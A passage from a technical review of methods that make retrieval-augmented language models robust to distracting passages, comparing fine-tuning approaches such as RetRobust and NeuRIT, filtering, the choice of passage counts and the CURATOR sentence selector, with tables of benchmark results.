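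RetRobust, the method Yoran and colleagues proposed in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, trains on one passage per prompt, either relevant or random, according to *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the released RetRobust model on prompts with several retrieved documents. Its accuracy averaged 56.1% over seven datasets, against 59.9% for the untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Compared with the untuned model, it scored 7.6 points lower on Natural Questions and 9.3 lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but about one point higher on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

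This fits the idea that robustness learned from single passages doesn't carry over to longer prompts. But the test comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, and the unfamiliar format may explain the result instead.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* tests much longer prompts, giving four models up to hundreds of passages for each question from Natural Questions. When the e5 retriever supplied the passages, accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply or levelled off. Accuracy kept rising or fell only slightly with BM25, an older keyword method, even though BM25 is a much weaker retriever, with a recall of 0.73 in its top 40 passages against 0.90 for e5.

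Coverage could explain part of this. A weak retriever is still finding new gold passages at rank 40, which hides the harm from the distractors, while a strong one has already found most of them. The researchers therefore ran a second test with coverage fixed. Every prompt had one gold passage and otherwise only passages without the answer, in random order. Accuracy fell as the prompts grew, and distractors from e5 did more harm than those from BM25 or a random draw.

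One of their examples, a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, shows why. e5's top five distractors are all about Nigeria, and most describe its winds or seasons. BM25's distractors include passages on the Gulf Stream and the climate of the United Kingdom, which are easier to dismiss.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, with no clear fall in accuracy when it read real search results. Random passages didn't lower its accuracy either, but the hard distractors did. The researchers suspect that its training data explains the difference, but they couldn't check.

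The same rise and fall appeared in medicine. The table gives the accuracy of Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, on two sets of medical questions.

| Passages | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 31.4 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 39.4 | 35.4 |
| BioASQ | 75.2 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 69.4 |

On PubMedQA, the model scores at least 13 points higher with one passage than with any larger number. PubMedQA's questions come from the titles of research papers, so the top passage is probably the abstract of the paper that the question came from, and the other passages are unnecessary. On BioASQ, the model does best with five passages, and it does worse with 20 than with none.

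Not every answer marked wrong is a real mistake. One question was when primary ossification centres, where bones begin to form, appear in an embryo. With one passage, the model answered "prenatal development", which was marked correct, but with five it answered "fetal development", which was marked wrong. Another error was real but didn't come from a distractor. Asked for the final season of *Downton Abbey*, the model answered "the sixth series" with one passage, but with five it gave the season's broadcast dates, which were in the gold passage.

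The simplest remedy was to reorder the passages, putting the highest-scoring ones at the beginning and end of the prompt. This helped consistently when there were many passages but made almost no difference when there were few. Lyu and colleagues found no such benefit on exam questions, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the task.

### Training on forty passages at a time

The researchers then fine-tuned three models, including the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on 50,000 examples, each with the top 40 passages. The examples came equally from Natural Questions, a set of conversations, a fact-checking dataset and the MMLU exam questions. On nine other datasets, the tuned models beat the ordinary chat versions, and their accuracy generally changed less as the number of passages grew. As noted earlier, though, Gemma 2's scores still fell between 10 and 40 passages.

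Some of the improvement could come from any fine-tuning on questions. A separate experiment controls for this better by adding the 50,000 retrieval examples to general chat training. Scores rose from 56.9 to 60.3 on Natural Questions and from 71.6 to 74.8 on TriviaQA, but fell from 5.9 to 5.6 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

In another version, the model had to write which passages were relevant and why before answering. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the example explanations used in training. This version did better still. When asked which English chemist discovered the most elements, the version without explanations answered William Ramsay. The version with them cited a passage crediting Humphry Davy with nine new elements, and answered correctly.

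The models trained to judge relevance explicitly also learned from a stronger model's explanations and had up to 256 tokens for each response instead of 32, so their advantage may not come from judging relevance. An equally long explanation that didn't discuss relevance might have helped too.

In the most useful experiment for comparing training prompts, researchers trained Gemma 2 on prompts with 10, 20 or 40 passages, or with a number that varied from example to example. Training with 40 passages gave the best accuracy on Natural Questions across the prompt lengths tested, including lengths much shorter than those in training.

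This result favours long training prompts more than the Fusion-in-Decoder experiments did, where training a reader on 21 passages made it slightly worse at reading two. The difference may come from how the researchers filled the prompts, since the top 40 passages contain the answer more often than the top 10, but a smaller share of them are gold passages.

### Whether the skill carries over

Akimoto and colleagues tested what happens when the share of gold passages changes after training. They trained small Fusion-in-Decoder readers on Natural Questions with ten passages per question, varying how many were gold. The scores measure exact match.

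| Gold passages in training | Tested with 1 gold in 10 | Tested with 3 gold in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69.8 | 88.6 |
| 3 in 10 | 53.9 | 93.0 |

Each reader does best on the mix it trained on, but a reader trained on good prompts loses 15.9 points when the prompts get worse, while one trained on poor prompts loses only 4.4 when they improve. A developer who doesn't know how good the retriever will be is therefore safer training with too many distractors than too few.

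The gap between the readers narrowed when Akimoto and colleagues fixed how much attention the readers gave to gold passages and to distractors. This again suggests that the gap came partly from differences in how selective the readers had become.

Other changes matter less. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, fine-tuning helped with every retriever tested, including two that supplied no training passages. Training on BM25 passages transferred better to Contriever, and training on e5 passages transferred better to BGE, which suggests that each retriever has its own typical distractors. Training on a mixture of BM25 and e5 passages worked best for all four retrievers. A model trained on questions from all four sources also did better on HotpotQA than models trained on the same number of examples from one source.

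Lee and colleagues' method, NeuRIT, tries to get the same robustness by changing only a small part of the model. They first look for neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, that respond strongly to adding a relevant or an irrelevant document to the prompt. About 400 HotpotQA questions were enough to choose 100 neurons for relevant documents, 100 for irrelevant ones and 30 that respond to both.

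Training then has two stages. In the first, the model is given useless documents and learns to write nothing. This stage updates only the neurons linked to irrelevant text. In the second, the model is given documents of mixed relevance and learns to summarize the relevant parts. This stage updates all the chosen neurons, plus the three layers with the most neurons linked to irrelevant text.

Although NeuRIT used only HotpotQA for training, it raised the average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on seven datasets from 60.1% to 66.3%. The gain was smaller for some other models, at 1.5 points for Mistral 7B and 2.6 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On five datasets, NeuRIT's gain over the untuned Llama 3 was similar with two retrievers, at 6.6 points with the original and 7.0 with Contriever.

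The neurons seem to matter little. On five datasets, the full method averaged 68.5%, and training just the three layers in the second stage gave 68.2%. Training three layers chosen at random gave 63.7%, so the choice of layers matters. But the chosen layers in Llama 3 were the last three, which a developer might have picked without examining any neurons.

Training with only the first stage, which taught the model to write nothing when none of the text was useful, lowered accuracy from the untuned model's 62.1% to 61.2%, because the model also wrote nothing when some of the text was useful. Training with both stages improved accuracy whether or not the documents contained the answer. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.7% when they did and from 20.4% to 25.8% when they didn't.

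### What a filter can afford to lose

Removing passages before the model reads them avoids the need to retrain it, but a filter can throw away the evidence. Take the invented reader from earlier, which answers 80% of questions correctly with a gold passage alone, 70% with four distractors added, and 10% without a gold passage. If a filter removes every distractor and keeps the gold passage with probability r, it helps when

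80r + 10(1 − r) > 70,

which means r must exceed about 86%. A filter that keeps 90% of gold passages would raise accuracy to 73%.

Now suppose the question needs two gold passages and the reader's accuracy falls to 10% if either is missing. If the filter's decisions are independent, it keeps both passages only 81% of the time and accuracy drops to 66.7%, so the same filter that helps with simple questions hurts with multi-hop ones.

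Once a reader model has been trained to ignore irrelevant passages, a filter must keep more of the gold passages to be worth using. If training raises accuracy among distractors from 70% to 75%, the filter must keep 93% of gold passages when a question needs one, and 96% when it needs two.

A filter is also of limited use when the retriever has found nothing relevant. The best it can do is pass on no text, so that the model answers from memory. In Shen and colleagues' AmbigQA results, the untuned Llama 2 scored 45.8 with no passage and 41.2 with a distracting one, so a filter that always removed the distracting passage would have gained 4.6 points on those questions.

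### Choosing the number of passages for each question

Iratni and colleagues tried the simplest kind of removal, which is to retrieve fewer passages. They trained a small model to predict from the question alone whether it needs two, three or four steps, and retrieved that many passages. The reader was Flan-T5-XL, without further training. These are exact-match scores on MuSiQue with their best retriever:

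| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Always five passages | 17.7 |
| Predicted number of passages | 16.2 |
| A language model picks the predicted number from the top five | 19.9 |
| A language model picks both the number and the passages | 17.1 |

Cutting the list of passages to the predicted number of steps lowered the score, and wrong predictions weren't the main reason. With a weaker retriever, using the true number of steps still scored only 12.8, compared with 14.1 for using five passages. If the second gold passage is ranked fourth, a two-passage limit removes it. The limit became useful once a language model, Mistral Nemo, chose which passages to keep.

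Iratni and colleagues also simulated a retriever that always finds every gold passage the limit allows. With this retriever, reading five passages scored 48.1, reading the predicted number scored 53.5, and reading the true number scored 56.4. Choosing the number of passages well therefore adds about 5 to 8 points when retrieval is perfect, while perfect retrieval itself adds about 30. A system with a weak retriever would gain more from improving retrieval first than from adjusting the number of passages.

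### Choosing sentences together

A filter that judges each passage alone can miss a passage that is relevant only in combination with another, as can a single-context reader. *CURATOR* (Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah, 2026) gives the example of a question about the river that flows through the host city of the 2012 Olympics. A sentence about the Thames flowing through London looks irrelevant unless it is read with another about London hosting the Games.

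Dasgupta and colleagues' selector, a model with about 4.5 billion parameters, reads the question and all the candidate sentences at once and scores each sentence. The reader then receives the highest-scoring sentences, up to a fixed number of tokens. The original model became worse at telling evidence from distractors as the number of candidates grew, so they fine-tuned it on sets of 8 to 128 candidates.

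In the larger sets, almost every candidate is a distractor. With three supporting sentences among 128, a model could be right 98% of the time by rejecting everything. To prevent this, the loss averages the two groups separately:

−(1/n₊) Σ log pᵢ − (1/n₋) Σ log(1 − pᵢ)

The first sum covers the n₊ supporting sentences, the second covers the n₋ distractors, and pᵢ is the model's probability that sentence i is evidence. Three supporting sentences then count as much as 125 distractors.

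The ablations resemble the comparison between single-context and multi-context training, but they test a selector instead of a reader. Training on one decision at a time improved the selector overall, but its performance still fell as candidates were added. Training on several decisions together, even in small sets, removed most of that decline. This is good evidence that joint training teaches something that separate examples don't, at least for spotting evidence.

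To test whether better selection leads to better answers, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the chosen sentences to a reader model with 120 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of MuSiQue questions the model answered correctly.

| Selection method | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURATOR | 48.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| Joint selection before training | 40.3 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 56.6 |
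| Re-ranker, single sentences | 39.7 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Re-ranker, larger chunks of text | 19.3 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 56.6 |

CURATOR's lead is 8.4 points at 128 tokens and nearly disappears at 2,048. With a reader this strong, removing distractors mainly reduces the amount of text needed. CURATOR gets within about a point of its best score with a quarter of the tokens, which matters when space is short or each token costs money, but it barely raises the reader's maximum accuracy.

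The selector also worked on material unlike its training data. With 128 tokens, it kept 68.0% of the evidence in legal contracts, compared with 59.4% for the best alternative, and 64.1% in financial reports, compared with 57.9%.

Answers improved much less than the completeness of the evidence did. At 512 tokens on MuSiQue, CURATOR selected the full set of supporting sentences about 31 times as often as the untrained selector did, but correct answers rose only from 47.1% to 55.7%. The reader model must often have answered without the full chain of facts, as the models tested by Tao and colleagues did.

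### Training and selection combined

Training and selection can also work together. Lee and colleagues tested several readers on the documents as retrieved, on the documents reordered by a re-ranker, and on a summary in place of the documents. They scored each by average accuracy on the seven datasets. InstructRAG trains a model to explain how the answer follows from noisy documents, and PA-RAG trains one to give informative, robust and well-cited answers.

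| Reader | As retrieved | Re-ranked | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untuned | 60.1 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| InstructRAG | 60.1 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| PA-RAG | 64.2 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| NeuRIT | 66.3 | 69.5 | 64.0 |

Re-ranking has no effect on the untuned reader but adds 3 to 4 points to each trained reader's score. The fine-tuned readers may have learned to rely on the best documents being in certain places, as those of Liao and colleagues did. The summary helps the two rival methods but lowers NeuRIT's score by 2.3 points. Lee and colleagues think this is because NeuRIT learned to extract evidence from raw documents, and a summary leaves it nothing to extract and no way to recover omitted facts.
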